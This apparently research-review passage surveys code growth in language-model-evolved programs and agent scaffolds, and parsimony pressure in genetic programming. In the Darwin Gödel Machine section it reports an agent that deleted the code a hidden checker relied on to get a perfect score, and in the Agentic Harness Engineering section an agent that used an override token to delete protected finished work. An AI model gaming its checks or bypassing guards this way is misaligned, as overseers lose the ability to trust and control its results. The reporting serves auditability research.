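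The model in their setting also had no goal and received no scores, whereas FunSearch and its successors prompt the model for a better program. This difference probably matters, because a request for improvement seems more likely to produce an extra search phase or a special case than a request for a small mutation. To test this, someone could tell the model to improve the program, show it the scores, choose parents at random and record program length. If the programs still grew, selection could not be the cause.

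### Which explanations carry over from GP

Crossover bias, the best candidate explanation for early growth in genetic programming, does not apply to code evolved by language models. It depends on subtree crossover producing many tiny programs that selection then discards. A language model revising a 150-line program has no comparable tendency to return a single variable.

The idea that idle code protects programs from random cuts also applies much less to code evolved by language models, because a language model does not choose its edits at random. In the runs of Assumpção and colleagues, 86 to 94 per cent of edits replaced at least four fifths of the parent program, and idle code gives little protection against changes that large.

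Removal bias arises in GP because harmless additions can be larger than harmless removals. Programmers, human or artificial, might have a similar bias if they find it safer to put a condition around old code than to delete it. If it is safer, edits that keep old code should pass tests more often. Ebrahimi and colleagues found the opposite. Of the repairs that kept the old code behind a condition, 72 per cent passed the tests, compared with 85 per cent of those that removed or replaced it. The models may have kept old code more often on harder tasks, so this result does not rule out the idea, but it does not support it either.

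Hitchhiking, in which idle code spreads because it sits beside something valuable, applies more easily to code evolved by language models. The model receives the whole text of a successful parent, including any useless parts. If it replies with a diff, the child inherits every line that the diff doesn't change. As in GP, hitchhiking is a better explanation of why surplus code persists than of why it grows. A model that tends to add code could cause the growth.

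The hardest argument to judge is Langdon and Poli's, that searches drift towards long programs because there are so many more of them than short ones. It does not depend on crossover, but it does depend on the search finding programs of each length roughly in proportion to how many exist. Language models tend to produce forms that resemble code from their training, and the chains in *Mutation Without Variation* kept returning to a few such forms. This makes undirected drift towards enormous programs less likely than in GP, though it does not prevent growth.

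The surplus code may also differ in kind from introns, because the old code that models kept behind a condition often still ran for some inputs. In the most common version, the new condition handled the reported problem and the old code remained the default for everything else. Methods for removing introns would leave such code in place, so a reviewer would have to work out whether the program still needs both paths.

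### Why the measurements disagree

Run length is one likely reason. The best programs in Pelleriti and colleagues' study were only about four to six edits away from their seeds. Langdon's main logic run did not fill up with perfect programs until generation 312, and the growth that best fits the definition of bloat came after that. Someone who stopped a GP run after six generations could easily have missed this bloat. Longer runs with language models are expensive. Even a typical run of 100 iterations took about 134 model calls and produced more than half a million tokens of output.

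Seed size affects the ratios. Adding 50 lines to a 100-line seed gives a ratio of 1.5, while adding them to a 1,000-line seed gives 1.05. The contest runs started from much larger programs than the mathematics runs, which is why they used about 2.8 times as many prompt tokens. A ratio near 1.0 could therefore hide additions that would be substantial in a small program. Assumpção and colleagues have the reverse problem, because their trivial starting programs had to grow before they could do anything.

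Contest problems do not inherently keep code at a constant length either. Liang and colleagues saw average lengths from 395 to 1,771 lines on the polygon problem, which is also one of the ten contest problems that Pelleriti and colleagues used. Different starting programs, models and ways of working led to very different amounts of code.

The format of the edits may also matter. When a model writes a diff, old lines stay unless it deletes them, whereas a full rewrite has to reproduce every line that is kept. Pelleriti and colleagues compared the two formats on one contest problem, using the same model. With diffs, 20 per cent of changed lines brought back an earlier line with different numbers, compared with 2 per cent for full rewrites. They did not make the same comparison for growth, so it is unclear which format produces longer programs.

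The official format also doesn't reliably show how a model edits. Assumpção and colleagues asked for targeted replacements in a diff format, but the model usually replaced most of the program, so their system is closer to one that uses full rewrites.

Models also differ in how much code they add. Among repairs that passed the tests and kept old code behind a condition, 98 per cent of GLM-4.6's were longer than the developer's version, but only 33 per cent of Opus 4.5's were. The three main studies of growth used different models, so some of their disagreement may come from the models rather than from evolution.

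### No measurements of human reading

None of these studies measured how well people understand the evolved code. Van Stein and colleagues describe token count as an indication of readability but did not test it on readers. In the study by Pelleriti and colleagues, one author checked the language model's labels by reading 200 edits and labelling them without seeing the model's labels. The two sets matched exactly for 74.5 per cent of the edits. The paper does not report how long the reading took or how difficult it was.

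Liang and colleagues came closest to assessing readability by having language models rate how easy the programs would be to maintain, though it is unknown whether people would agree with the ratings. On the polygon and circle-packing problems, programs written under the openness statement received lower average ratings than the shorter ones written under the conservation statement, but the two sets of ratings overlapped.

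The extra constants in the mathematics programs could be a bigger obstacle for a human reader than the extra lines. It is easy to see that a line sets a cooling rate to 0.99992, but the code gives no reason why the value is not 0.99988. In the triangle run, the search switched back and forth between the two.

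## Do evolved agent scaffolds become harder to audit?

In the best-documented runs, evolved agent scaffolds grew longer and developed hard-to-trace dependencies between their parts. Both changes probably make auditing harder, but the evidence is indirect because researchers have mostly measured how many tasks the evolved agents solve rather than how well a person could review them.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own scaffold

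The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after a theoretical program, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with benchmark tests. The search starts from a single coding agent with two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that displays files and overwrites them whole. The search changes the agent's scaffold but not its language model.

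Each iteration has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A language model studies the log of a task that the parent failed, together with the parent's code and the test results, and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent receives the proposal in the form of an ordinary software issue and edits its own code to carry it out, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 benchmark tasks, and on more if it does well.
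5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

In the experiments, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnosed problems from the parent's logs, and the parent only wrote the code. The paper's overview instead describes the parent as analysing its own logs.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

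An agent that solves half of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. With nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20 per cent. Weak agents can therefore still be chosen as parents, and some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents. The formula has no term for size, so a scaffold's length matters only if it affects the score.

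After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues in open-source Python projects, up from 20 per cent at the start. In a second run, on a set of exercises in several programming languages called Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Newer models have long overtaken the ones used in these runs, but the edits are still informative because the paper prints them in full.

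### Six edits and 308 extra lines

Six edits lead from the starting agent to the best SWE-bench agent. The line counts below are calculated from the positions in the printed diffs and exclude test files.

| Edit | What it does | File | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that the agent has changed something other than tests, and retries if not | Main program | +73 lines |
| 2 | Lets the agent view part of a file | Edit tool | +57 lines |
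| 3 | Replaces whole-file overwriting with the replacement of an exact piece of text | Edit tool | +30 lines |
| 4 | Summarises the conversation when it gets too long for the model | Model interface | +77 lines |
| 5 | Produces up to three solutions and picks the best | Main program | +41 lines |
| 6 | Shows the agent its earlier solutions and their test scores | Main program | +30 lines |

Every edit made the scaffold longer. The main program grew from 203 to 347 lines and the edit tool from 155 to 242. In the Polyglot run, the main program grew from 188 to about 450 lines. The first three SWE-bench edits also added 196 lines of tests, which should help a reviewer. A reviewer can still read a scaffold of this size in full. The growth as a whole came with a large rise in score, so it was not bloat, but the experiment does not show which of the six edits were necessary.

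At least a little of the new code does nothing. The fourth edit adds a system_message argument to a function, then overwrites its value before the new code uses it. A backward pass like Brameier's could find such code.

The same edit also appears to contain a bug. When the conversation is too long, the function summarises everything except the two most recent messages and calls itself again. If those two messages alone are too long, each later call fails in the same way. The edit doesn't limit the number of attempts, so the function would keep calling itself until it reached Python's recursion limit. The code is conventional and commented, and the problem is easy to see once someone has pointed it out. A benchmark would reveal it only if one of the tasks produced two messages of that length.

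The third edit removed the old overwrite command, which shows that the search can remove features as well as add them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compare the resulting agent with another whose change was also meant to make smaller edits possible. The other agent kept the old command and added editing by line and by word, which took its edit tool from 155 lines to 317. It scored 23.3 per cent, while the agent that replaced the command, which was a smaller change, scored 40.5 per cent. The two agents had different parents, so the comparison is not controlled.

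### Little reward for deletion

The system's design makes this growth unsurprising. The diagnosis prompt directs the model to think about "what feature or tool could be added or improved". It recommends modifying existing tools over inventing new ones where possible, but it includes no suggestion to look for parts the agent could do without. A child that was shorter than its parent but scored the same would join the archive with no advantage.

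The first of the six edits goes further and builds a bias against deletion into the agent. The new check looks for changed files by searching the agent's patch (its proposed set of changes) for their new names. A deleted file has no new name, so if a patch only deletes files, the check reports "No files modified" and the agent has to try again. One of the edit's own tests confirms this behaviour. The agent runs the same main program when it works on its own code, so a descendant that tried to improve itself only by deleting an unused file would get the same response.

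Two systems from 2026 do no more to encourage deletion. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide the scaffold into seven kinds of component, each stored in its own files. The components include the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, long-term memory and middleware, which is code that runs before or after model calls and tool use. A separate "evolve agent" revises these files after each round of tests. It may remove components as well as add them, but its instructions require every change to be "traceable to specific failure evidence", and surplus code that causes no failure leaves no such evidence. The agent must record each change as new, an improvement or a rollback, and none of these categories fits the removal of something that works but is unnecessary. The agent also may not delete the system prompt's original rules, and Lin and colleagues say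 their system does not yet handle long-term cleanup properly.

The other system comes from Salesforce and is additive by design. In each round of Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, a model proposes a small addition aimed at a task that the agent currently fails. The system then compares the child's success rate with its parent's on every task. Call the sum of all the differences g, and the sum of the losses alone R. The child qualifies if

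g > 0 and R ≤ δ

where δ is a small tolerance. For example, suppose a parent always solves one task, solves a second in two attempts out of three, and never solves a third. Its child always solves the first and third but solves the second only once in three attempts. The gain is 1 and the loss is 1/3, so g is 2/3, and the child qualifies if δ is at least 1/3. A child that drops some useless code and performs exactly as before has g = 0 and does not qualify.

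The archive keeps that child anyway, and the system can later merge it with others, combining the additions of several lineages. The system accepts the merged scaffold if it solves everything that any of its parents solved. The merged scaffold can therefore keep every addition from every parent, even if two additions do the same job.

| System | What an edit is meant to do | What happens to a deletion that leaves the score unchanged |
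|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Add or improve a feature or tool | The child joins the archive with no advantage |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | Fix an observed failure | The evolve agent has no evidence with which to justify it |
| DarwinX | Solve a task that the agent fails | The child does not meet the requirement for a gain |

None of these systems selects for length directly. In the size equation, most of the pressure to grow probably comes from the operator, because the model that writes the changes has instructions to extend the scaffold. Selection can add to this pressure when the extra features raise the score.

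### How one rule became a guard with exceptions

It is hard to tell from a scaffold's total number of lines how its parts affect one another. Lin and colleagues describe one set of changes in enough detail to trace these effects over several rounds. Their scaffold started with one tool, which ran shell commands, and no memory or middleware. They ran ten rounds on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on long jobs at the command line. GPT-5.4 powered both the agent under test and the agent that revised it.

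A recurring failure was that the agent completed a task and then ruined the result while tidying up. In one task it had to write a program that rendered an image. It produced the correct image, checked it, and then deleted it along with its temporary files. The scaffold dealt with this problem in stages:

- For the second round, the evolve agent appended 68 lines of general rules to the system prompt, including advice on checking the final state before finishing.
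- For the fifth round it added a rule against resetting finished work, together with a guard inside the shell tool. When the agent runs a successful final check, the guard works out from the command which files matter and blocks later commands that would delete them. The agent can override the block by adding a special token to its command.
- For the sixth round it extended the guard to the scripts that had produced the results. It also added middleware that watches for seven risky patterns of behaviour and issues warnings.
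- In the seventh round the agent set up a working web server, then used the override token to delete the web page and empty the repository, so as to leave things clean for grading.
- For the eighth round the evolve agent changed the guard so that the token no longer works for deleting protected files, unless they are in the temporary directory. It also moved the warnings to a place where the model was less likely to ignore them.

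Each step responds to a failure, and the eighth round had the highest score of the run. But the scaffold also became harder to reason about. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether the agent can delete a given file. The original scaffold had no special protection for any file. In the final one, the answer depends on where the file is, whether the agent has already run a successful check, which file names the guard extracted from that command, and whether the agent adds the token. The relevant text is spread across the system prompt, a tool description, the shell tool and the middleware. By the end of the run, the shell tool alone was 1,364 lines long.

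Lin and colleagues report that the guard also sometimes makes the agent stop too early on hard tasks. In the seventh round, after the overall score had fallen from 75.8 to 73.0 per cent, the evolve agent could have removed the guard or the middleware, but it patched both instead.

### Effects that are hard to attribute

A reviewer who wants to simplify a scaffold needs to know what each part contributes. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding one evolved component at a time to the starting scaffold:

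| Components added | Tasks solved | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | |
| Memory, with 12 lessons | 75.3% | +5.6 points |
| Tools, mainly the shell tool | 73.0% | +3.3 points |
| Middleware | 71.9% | +2.2 points |
| System prompt, with 79 lines of rules | 67.4% | −2.3 points |
| All four | 77.0% | +7.3 points |

The gains from the three components that helped on their own add up to 11.1 points, but the full scaffold gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to overlap between the memory, the middleware and the prompt, which all push the agent to verify its work before finishing. Together they make it repeat the same checks.

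Overlap of this kind would make an audit harder. If two components do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, and a reviewer who tested them separately would conclude that neither did anything. Removing both could then break the agent. An evolved formula that multiplied two zeros posed the same difficulty.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran agents through the same benchmark eight times and found that a single agent's score varied between passes with a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.8 points. The percentages in the table are consistent with two passes each, so the differences of two or three points for the middleware and the prompt could easily be chance. The shortfall of 3.8 points could also be chance, since it combines the errors of five measurements. If the loss from the prompt is included, the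 separate effects add up to 8.8 points and most of the shortfall disappears. The benefit from the memory is more likely to be real.

The evolve agent's own predictions offer another test of how well anyone understands the changes. For every edit it had to name the tasks that it expected to fix and those that it might break. Lin and colleagues compared these lists with what happened in the next round:

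| Prediction | Share of named tasks that changed as predicted | Share of actual changes that it had named |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edit would fix | 33.7% | 51.4% |
| Same, for random guesses | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edit might break | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Same, for random guesses | 5.6% | 5.4% |

The agent predicted about half of the improvements but only one in nine of the regressions. Some of those regressions were probably random and therefore unpredictable. A human reviewer who relied on the agent's account of an edit would understand the edit's purpose fairly well but get almost no warning of its side effects. People might spot side effects better than the agent did, but the experiment did not test this.

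Side effects also seem to be common. Wang and colleagues applied four evolutionary methods, including Agentic Harness Engineering, to two scaffolds and two benchmarks, producing 16 evolved agents. They counted a task as covered if an agent solved it at least once in eight attempts. All 16 agents covered some tasks that the original scaffold had not, and all 16 lost some that it had. One agent for banking tasks scored 5.2 points higher on average than its original, having gained 13 tasks and lost 10. Some turnover would occur even if the same agent were tested twice, because an agent that solves a task only one time in ten could easily solve it in one set of eight attempts and not in the other. Even so, a reviewer can tell little from the overall score about how much an agent's behaviour has changed.

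Wang and colleagues also found that the benefit of a change can depend on which other changes accompany it. This supports the idea that components interact, and it does not rely on the figures above. They then used their analysis to redesign the search as EvoAudit, which changes how the system picks parents, diagnoses failures, writes edits and decides which edits to keep. EvoAudit improved on its reference method with both scaffolds and on both benchmarks. Despite its name, EvoAudit is a method for evolving better agents, and because those results measure task performance, they do not show whether its scaffolds are easier for people to check.

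The DarwinX results are similarly hard to break down. Zhang, Dai and colleagues attribute a 7.7-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to a bundle of evolved skills (instructions that the agent loads when they are relevant) for verifying work and sticking to the terms of the task. They do not claim to have isolated each skill's effect, so a reviewer can reasonably conclude that the bundle helps, but not that every skill in it does.

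### Prompts and tool descriptions escape code metrics

Measures designed for programs miss much of what changes in a scaffold. If a prompt is stored in a text file, a tool that analyses Python code ignores it. If the prompt is inside the program, Halstead volume counts all of it as one token, the same as the number 5. Cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth stay the same however many conditions the prompt contains. The 68 lines of rules in Lin and colleagues' second round specified different behaviour for many situations but added no branches to the code.

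A prompt's word count can show that the prompt has grown, but not which rules affect the agent or which of them depend on code elsewhere. Lin and colleagues suggest that their evolved prompt did badly on its own because the agent could not follow the prompt's rules properly without the matching tools, middleware and memory. A sentence in a prompt can depend on a particular tool without any record of the connection, whereas an import statement usually records when one Python file uses another.

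A related problem arises when an edit changes a tool's code but not its description, which the language model relies on to decide how to use the tool. In the Polyglot run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, one edit gave the agent a command for inserting text, described as taking the "line number where to insert text". If the agent asked for line 5, the new text became line 5. A later edit changed the code so that the text goes after the given line and becomes line 6, but it didn't update the description or the message that reports an insertion at line 5. The change also prevents the command from inserting text above the first line of an existing file.

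The later edit made the file four lines longer and added a comment, "Insert at the correct position", above the new behaviour. The edit would not stand out on any standard measure of complexity. To find the discrepancy, a reviewer has to compare the code with the tool's English description, which the edit did not change. The new behaviour may suit some models better, since other editing tools also insert text after the line they are given, but the description is now misleading.

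Testing each of 79 prompt lines by running the agent with and without it would take thousands of runs, and would still miss lines that matter only in combination. Given the variation that Wang and colleagues measured, a two-point effect could be undetectable even after two full passes through 89 tasks.

### What a record of every change allows

Zhang, Hu and colleagues anticipated some of these difficulties, warning in their safety section that repeated self-modification could produce "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic" and so hinder human understanding and control. The section does not measure complexity or interpretability. Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, also mentions the risk of systems "too complicated for manual human oversight" in its own account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

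Both describe the archive as a safeguard because it keeps every version of the agent and the changes that led to it. A reviewer can then read one edit at a time instead of making sense of the whole final scaffold at once. This can be manageable, as it is with the six SWE-bench edits. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that they inspected logs and modifications by hand and found no sign that the agents had memorised the answers to particular tests.

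The archive also helped the researchers catch an agent that cheated. The underlying model sometimes wrote text that looked like tool output when it had not used a tool. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to evolve agents that didn't do this. The scaffold marked every real tool use with special tokens, and a checking program detected imitations by looking for those tokens in the model's ordinary text. The agents could not see the checking program and were told to leave the tokens alone.

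One agent reached the maximum score after two modifications. It had removed the code that recorded the tokens, so the checking program had nothing to find. The model could still invent tool output. Sakana AI says the traceable lineage let the team catch this quickly.

The edit replaces the markers with a tidier data format, with the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". Someone who read only the diff would probably take it for routine refactoring. To recognise the problem, a reviewer had to know that a program outside the agent's code depended on those markers. The people who examined this edit had designed the checking program, and a perfect score after two changes gave them a reason to look. An outside reviewer of a longer lineage would have neither advantage.

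A change record also shows only what each edit did when the system made it, and a later edit can alter that effect, as happened with the override token. Agentic Harness Engineering stores each change separately, with the failure that prompted it, the suspected cause and the predicted effects. This should save reviewers time if the explanations are accurate, but they come from the same agent that failed to foresee eight out of nine regressions, so reviewers cannot treat them as independent evidence.

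Limiting what a scaffold can change is easier than reviewing every change afterwards. Lin and colleagues give the evolve agent write access only to the scaffold's own files, so it cannot change the test results, the program that checks the answers or the language model's settings. Reviewers then have fewer kinds of tampering to look for, and the protection does not weaken as the scaffold grows. In the experiment with the tokens, the agents could edit the code that produced the evidence, and only an instruction protected it.

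Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine paper nor *Agentic Harness Engineering* reports how long people took to review a scaffold or what share of its faults they found. Researchers could measure both by planting faults in agents from the published lineages. One group of reviewers could receive the starting agent, a second its descendant six edits later, and a third that descendant with the six diffs. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much the record of changes helps.

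### How much scaffold an agent needs

Whether a large evolved scaffold is worth auditing depends on how much better it performs than a small one. Mini-SWE-Agent, which Wang and colleagues call MiniSWE, is a deliberately simple coding agent whose core is about 100 lines of Python. With GPT-5.4 and before any evolution, it succeeded in 65.9 per cent of its attempts on Terminal-Bench 2, compared with 69.9 per cent for Codex, OpenAI's much more elaborate coding agent. After evolution with Lin and colleagues' method, MiniSWE reached 70.2 per cent.

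The starting scaffold in Lin and colleagues' own experiment was also modest. It had only a shell tool and succeeded in 69.7 per cent of attempts, 2.2 points below Codex but above two other scaffolds designed by people, which succeeded in 62.9 and 47.2 per cent. The evolved version reached 77.0 per cent, a worthwhile gain on the benchmark used to evolve it.

Most of that gain did not carry over to other work. When Lin and colleagues tried both versions on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the evolved scaffold solved 75.6 per cent and the original 75.2 per cent, a difference of two tasks. The evolved scaffold also used 12 per cent fewer tokens. For a team that mainly fixes issues in existing software, the lower token use might justify reviewing a shell tool of 1,364 lines, but the extra success hardly would.

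Weaker models gained more from the evolved scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2, it raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 at two other reasoning settings. Lin and colleagues think weaker models depend more on the routines built into the scaffold, while a stronger model can produce those routines without it.

If so, parts of a scaffold may become unnecessary when a team switches to a better model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues similarly observe that newer models have allowed simpler scaffolds on coding benchmarks, though they expect that models will never fully replace some components, such as external memory and advanced tools. A search that only adds to its scaffold will not show which parts have become unnecessary. Running a minimal scaffold alongside the evolved one whenever the model changes would at least show how much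 the additional code still contributes.

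## What happens when shorter programs are rewarded?

Rewarding shorter programs can keep evolved programs much smaller with little loss of fitness, but the reward needs careful tuning. It does not reliably make programs easier to read, because the system rewards only reductions in the measure of size it uses. GP researchers call any selection rule that favours smaller programs parsimony pressure, and they have used such rules since the early 1990s. Most of these rules would favour a program over its parent if it behaved the same but had less useless code. None of the scaffold searches in the last section favoured such programs.

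### A price for every node

The simplest rule subtracts a charge for size from each program's fitness:

adjusted fitness = fitness − c × size

The number c, called the parsimony coefficient, is the amount subtracted from a program's fitness for each node it contains. If c is 0.1, a program with ten more nodes than another needs an original fitness more than one point higher to have the higher adjusted fitness. The system uses the adjusted fitness only to choose parents, and still uses the original fitness to decide whether a program has solved the problem.

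The outcome for the four-program population from the discussion of the size equation depends heavily on c. Without a penalty, its mean size was expected to rise from 12.5 to 13.33 nodes.

| c | Size 5, fitness 2 | Size 10, fitness 3 | Size 15, fitness 4 | Size 20, fitness 3 | Expected mean size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13.33 |
| 0.02 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 13.18 |
| 0.14 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 11 |

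A penalty of 0.02 is too weak to stop the growth. At 0.14 the population shrinks, although the fittest program is still the most likely parent. At 0.25 the adjusted scores are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and −2, so the ranking depends on size alone. The smallest program, which is the worst at the task, would win every tournament it entered. Over many generations, the population fills with tiny, useless programs.

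The right value of c depends on the scale of the scores and the operations available, so a good value for one task may be far too high or too low for another. A value that suits one part of a run can also be wrong for another part. Kubalík, in *Genetic Programming & Bloat*, describes a task where raising the score from 0.90 to 0.91 is a much bigger achievement than raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. If c is 0.001, the easy improvement can offset the penalty for up to 200 extra nodes, but the hard one can offset it for only 10. The penalty also has more effect late in a run, when the scores have converged but the sizes have not.

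One variant penalizes a program only for nodes beyond a threshold number, so selection among programs below it depends only on fitness. This no longer rewards programs for shrinking to almost nothing, but the user has to choose the threshold as well as the size of the penalty.

Average results can hide these collapses. Soule and Foster (1998) found that parsimony pressure made GP perform worse in many cases, but they traced the poor averages to some populations that failed while others under the same pressure did well. When trying a penalty, it helps to look at individual runs, because a mediocre average may combine good small programs with useless ones.

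### Recalculating the price in every generation

Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, worked out how to set c from the population itself. By their size equation, mean size stays level on average if size and fitness have a covariance of zero. A linear penalty changes the covariance by a known amount:

Cov(size, fitness − c × size) = Cov(size, fitness) − c × Var(size)

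Here Var(size) is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean size. The right-hand side is zero when

c = Cov(size, fitness) / Var(size)

In the example, the four sizes lie 7.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 7.5 nodes from the mean. The squares of these distances average 31.25. The covariance was 2.5, so c = 2.5 / 31.25 = 0.08. The adjusted fitnesses are 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 1.4, which add up to 8, and the expected mean size is

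(5 × 1.6 + 10 × 2.2 + 15 × 2.8 + 20 × 1.4) / 8 = 100 / 8 = 12.5

The mean stays the same, and the fittest program is still the most likely parent. The system has to repeat the calculation each generation because the covariance and variance change.

This rule keeps average program size steady instead of minimising it. If the 20-node program had a fitness of 1 instead of 3, the covariance would be −1.25 and c would be −0.04. The rule would then add a small bonus for each extra node, because average program size would otherwise shrink.

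The same algebra can steer the population towards a different size. To change the mean size by an expected Δ nodes, the system needs

c = (Cov(size, fitness) − Δ × mean fitness) / (Var(size) − Δ × mean size)

To bring the original example down to 12 nodes, Δ is −0.5 and c is 4 / 37.5, or about 0.107.

Poli and McPhee report that they controlled average program size tightly, even when they made the target rise and fall during a run. In tests on the 6-multiplexer over 500 generations, one target stayed at 150 nodes, another rose by one node per generation, and a third oscillated between 100 and 200 nodes. In another version, they left program size uncontrolled until the mean reached 250 nodes, then held it there.

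The formula is exact only for fitness-proportional selection, and it controls the average program size, so individual programs can still be much larger. The user also has to choose that average, and a mean of 150 nodes might be more than enough for one task but too small to allow any solution to another.

### Rules that compare size and fitness separately

Other rules don't set a fitness penalty for each node. The 2002 paper *Fighting Bloat with Nonparametric Parsimony Pressure* contrasts them with methods that combine size and score into a final fitness.

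Lexicographic parsimony pressure uses size only to break ties. In a tournament, the fitter program wins. If two programs are equally fit, the smaller one wins, and if they are also the same size, the system picks one at random. In the example, the 10-node and 20-node programs both have a fitness of 3, so the 10-node program would win between them, but the 15-node program is fitter and would beat both.

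The rule has nothing to tune, but it works only if ties are common. It would have applied constantly in Langdon's logic task, where whole populations ended up with the same score. In curve fitting, two programs rarely have exactly the same error, so a program with a hundred extra nodes can win by a difference in the sixth decimal place.

Bucketing deliberately creates ties. The system sorts the population by fitness, divides it into a fixed number of groups and treats all programs in a group as equally fit. Programs with identical scores always go into the same group. If the four-program population is divided into two groups, the 15-node program is alone in the top group and the other three share the bottom one. The 5-node program now beats the 10-node program, even though its fitness is lower. Larger groups give size more influence. A variant called ratio bucketing makes the groups larger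 at the bottom than at the top, so that size matters mostly among poor programs.

Double tournament selects parents in two stages. The system first holds several ordinary tournaments on fitness, and the winners then compete on size. The smaller finalist wins with a set probability, because always choosing it would often favour small programs too strongly. At 70 per cent, a larger program that did well in the first stage can still become a parent, while at 50 per cent size has no influence. The size stage can also come first.

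Pareto selection treats fitness and size as two separate goals. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. In the example, the 10-node program dominates the 20-node one because it has the same fitness and half the nodes. None of the other three dominates another, because the smaller programs have lower fitness. The system favours programs that nothing dominates. At the end, the user receives a range of these programs and can decide how much extra accuracy would justify ten more nodes. But however badly a single-node program performs, it stays in this group unless another single-node program beats it, so much of the search can go towards programs that nobody would use.

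The Tarpeian method, which Poli introduced in 2003, gives the worst possible score to some randomly chosen programs of above-average size. In the example, only the programs of 15 and 20 nodes are at risk:

| Programs given a fitness of 0 | Expected mean size |
|---|---|
| None | 13.33 |
| 15 nodes | 12.5 |
| 20 nodes | 11.11 |
| Both | 8 |

If each of the two programs has a one-in-four chance of being rejected, the expected mean size is about 12.4, close to the current 12.5. The system can decide which programs to reject before running them, so it saves the time needed to score some of its largest programs. But a rejected program may be the best in the population, as the 15-node program is here.

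### Which rule works best

*A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming* (Luke and Panait, 2006) tested nine methods on four problems. Luke and Panait added each method to a fixed limit on tree depth, because their experiments had shown that a limit and a penalty together generally control bloat better than either alone. They looked at which methods did well on each problem and which settings worked across all four.

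Despite its awkward coefficient, the linear penalty was still a serious competitor in 2008, when Silva included it and double tournament among the state-of-the-art methods she compared with her own. She tested them on four problems: fitting a curve, guiding an artificial ant along a food trail, checking whether five bits contain an even number of ones, and reproducing an 11-bit multiplexer. Her method, which adjusts a size limit during the run, matched some of the best existing methods without adding a parameter.

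*Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) later compared the Tarpeian method, double tournament and the two forms of bucketing on six problems. Double tournament and the Tarpeian method did well on all six, but on a regression problem with constants, ratio bucketing and double tournament beat the other two. Double tournament is therefore the safest first choice among these four, though the best method depends on the task.

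More recent results come mainly from symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits data. *Differentiable Genetic Programming for High-dimensional Symbolic Regression* (2023) compared the best models from six methods on eight real data sets. Standard GP produced the largest formulas on every data set, and the three GP methods with explicit size control produced far smaller ones. On satellite images, for example, the formulas from two of these three methods averaged 61 and 65 nodes.

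DSR, a method based on neural networks, found even smaller formulas, but they did much worse on new data than those from the GP methods. The paper infers that they were too simple. DSR works differently from parsimony pressure, but setting the parsimony coefficient too high carries the same risk that a formula can be short because it leaves out something it needs.

### What the pressure does not measure

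These rules reduce whatever the system counts, and the count may have little to do with how easy the code is to follow. Here are two Python tests for whether y is a leap year:

```
y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
```

```
y % (4 if y % 100 else 16) == 0
```

The first, with 19 tokens, is the familiar calendar rule that a leap year is divisible by 4 and, if it is a century year, also by 400. The second has 13 tokens and gives the same answer for every whole number, because a number divisible by 100 is also divisible by 400 exactly when it is divisible by 16. A system that measured length in tokens would select the second version under every rule above, although a reviewer would need much longer to check it.

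Counting lines rewards programs that put several steps on one line, and counting characters rewards one-letter names and the removal of comments. Names don't affect node counts in GP, but a sine and an addition count the same.

Virgolin and colleagues offer an alternative, a survey-based equation that penalises functions such as sine much more heavily than extra nodes. They compared it with a node count by using each as the second goal in Pareto selection. They ran each version 50 times on each data set, with 1,000 formulas, 100 generations and a limit of 100 nodes.

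The formulas evolved with the equation were typically longer, but the more accurate ones usually contained fewer non-arithmetic operations and fewer direct combinations of them. These are the medians for house prices in Boston, taken near the accurate end of the trade-off:

| Second goal | Nodes | Predicted loss of interpretability | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted interpretability | 9 | 4.7 points | 0.287 |
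| Number of nodes | 4 | 7.4 points | 0.338 |

The shorter formulas have worse predicted interpretability because they use functions such as sine, which let a very short formula fit the data better. The difference in error on this data set could be due to chance, unlike the differences on several other data sets.

Virgolin and colleagues suggest that the equation also helped the search by preserving variety. The equation depends on four features of a formula instead of one, so more formulas can coexist without one dominating another. A better second goal can therefore improve both accuracy and predicted interpretability. However, one group of formulas had evolved to do well on that prediction, which partly explains its advantage in predicted interpretability.

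Much recent research on parsimony pressure aims to improve accuracy on new data more than readability. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why smaller formulas might help, by deriving an upper limit on how much worse a formula can do on new data than on its training data. One part of this limit grows with the logarithm of the number of possible tree structures, and large trees have far more possible structures than small ones. With more candidates, the search is more likely to find one that fits the training data by luck. Parsimony pressure reduces this risk by steering the search towards smaller structures, but the argument does not address readability.

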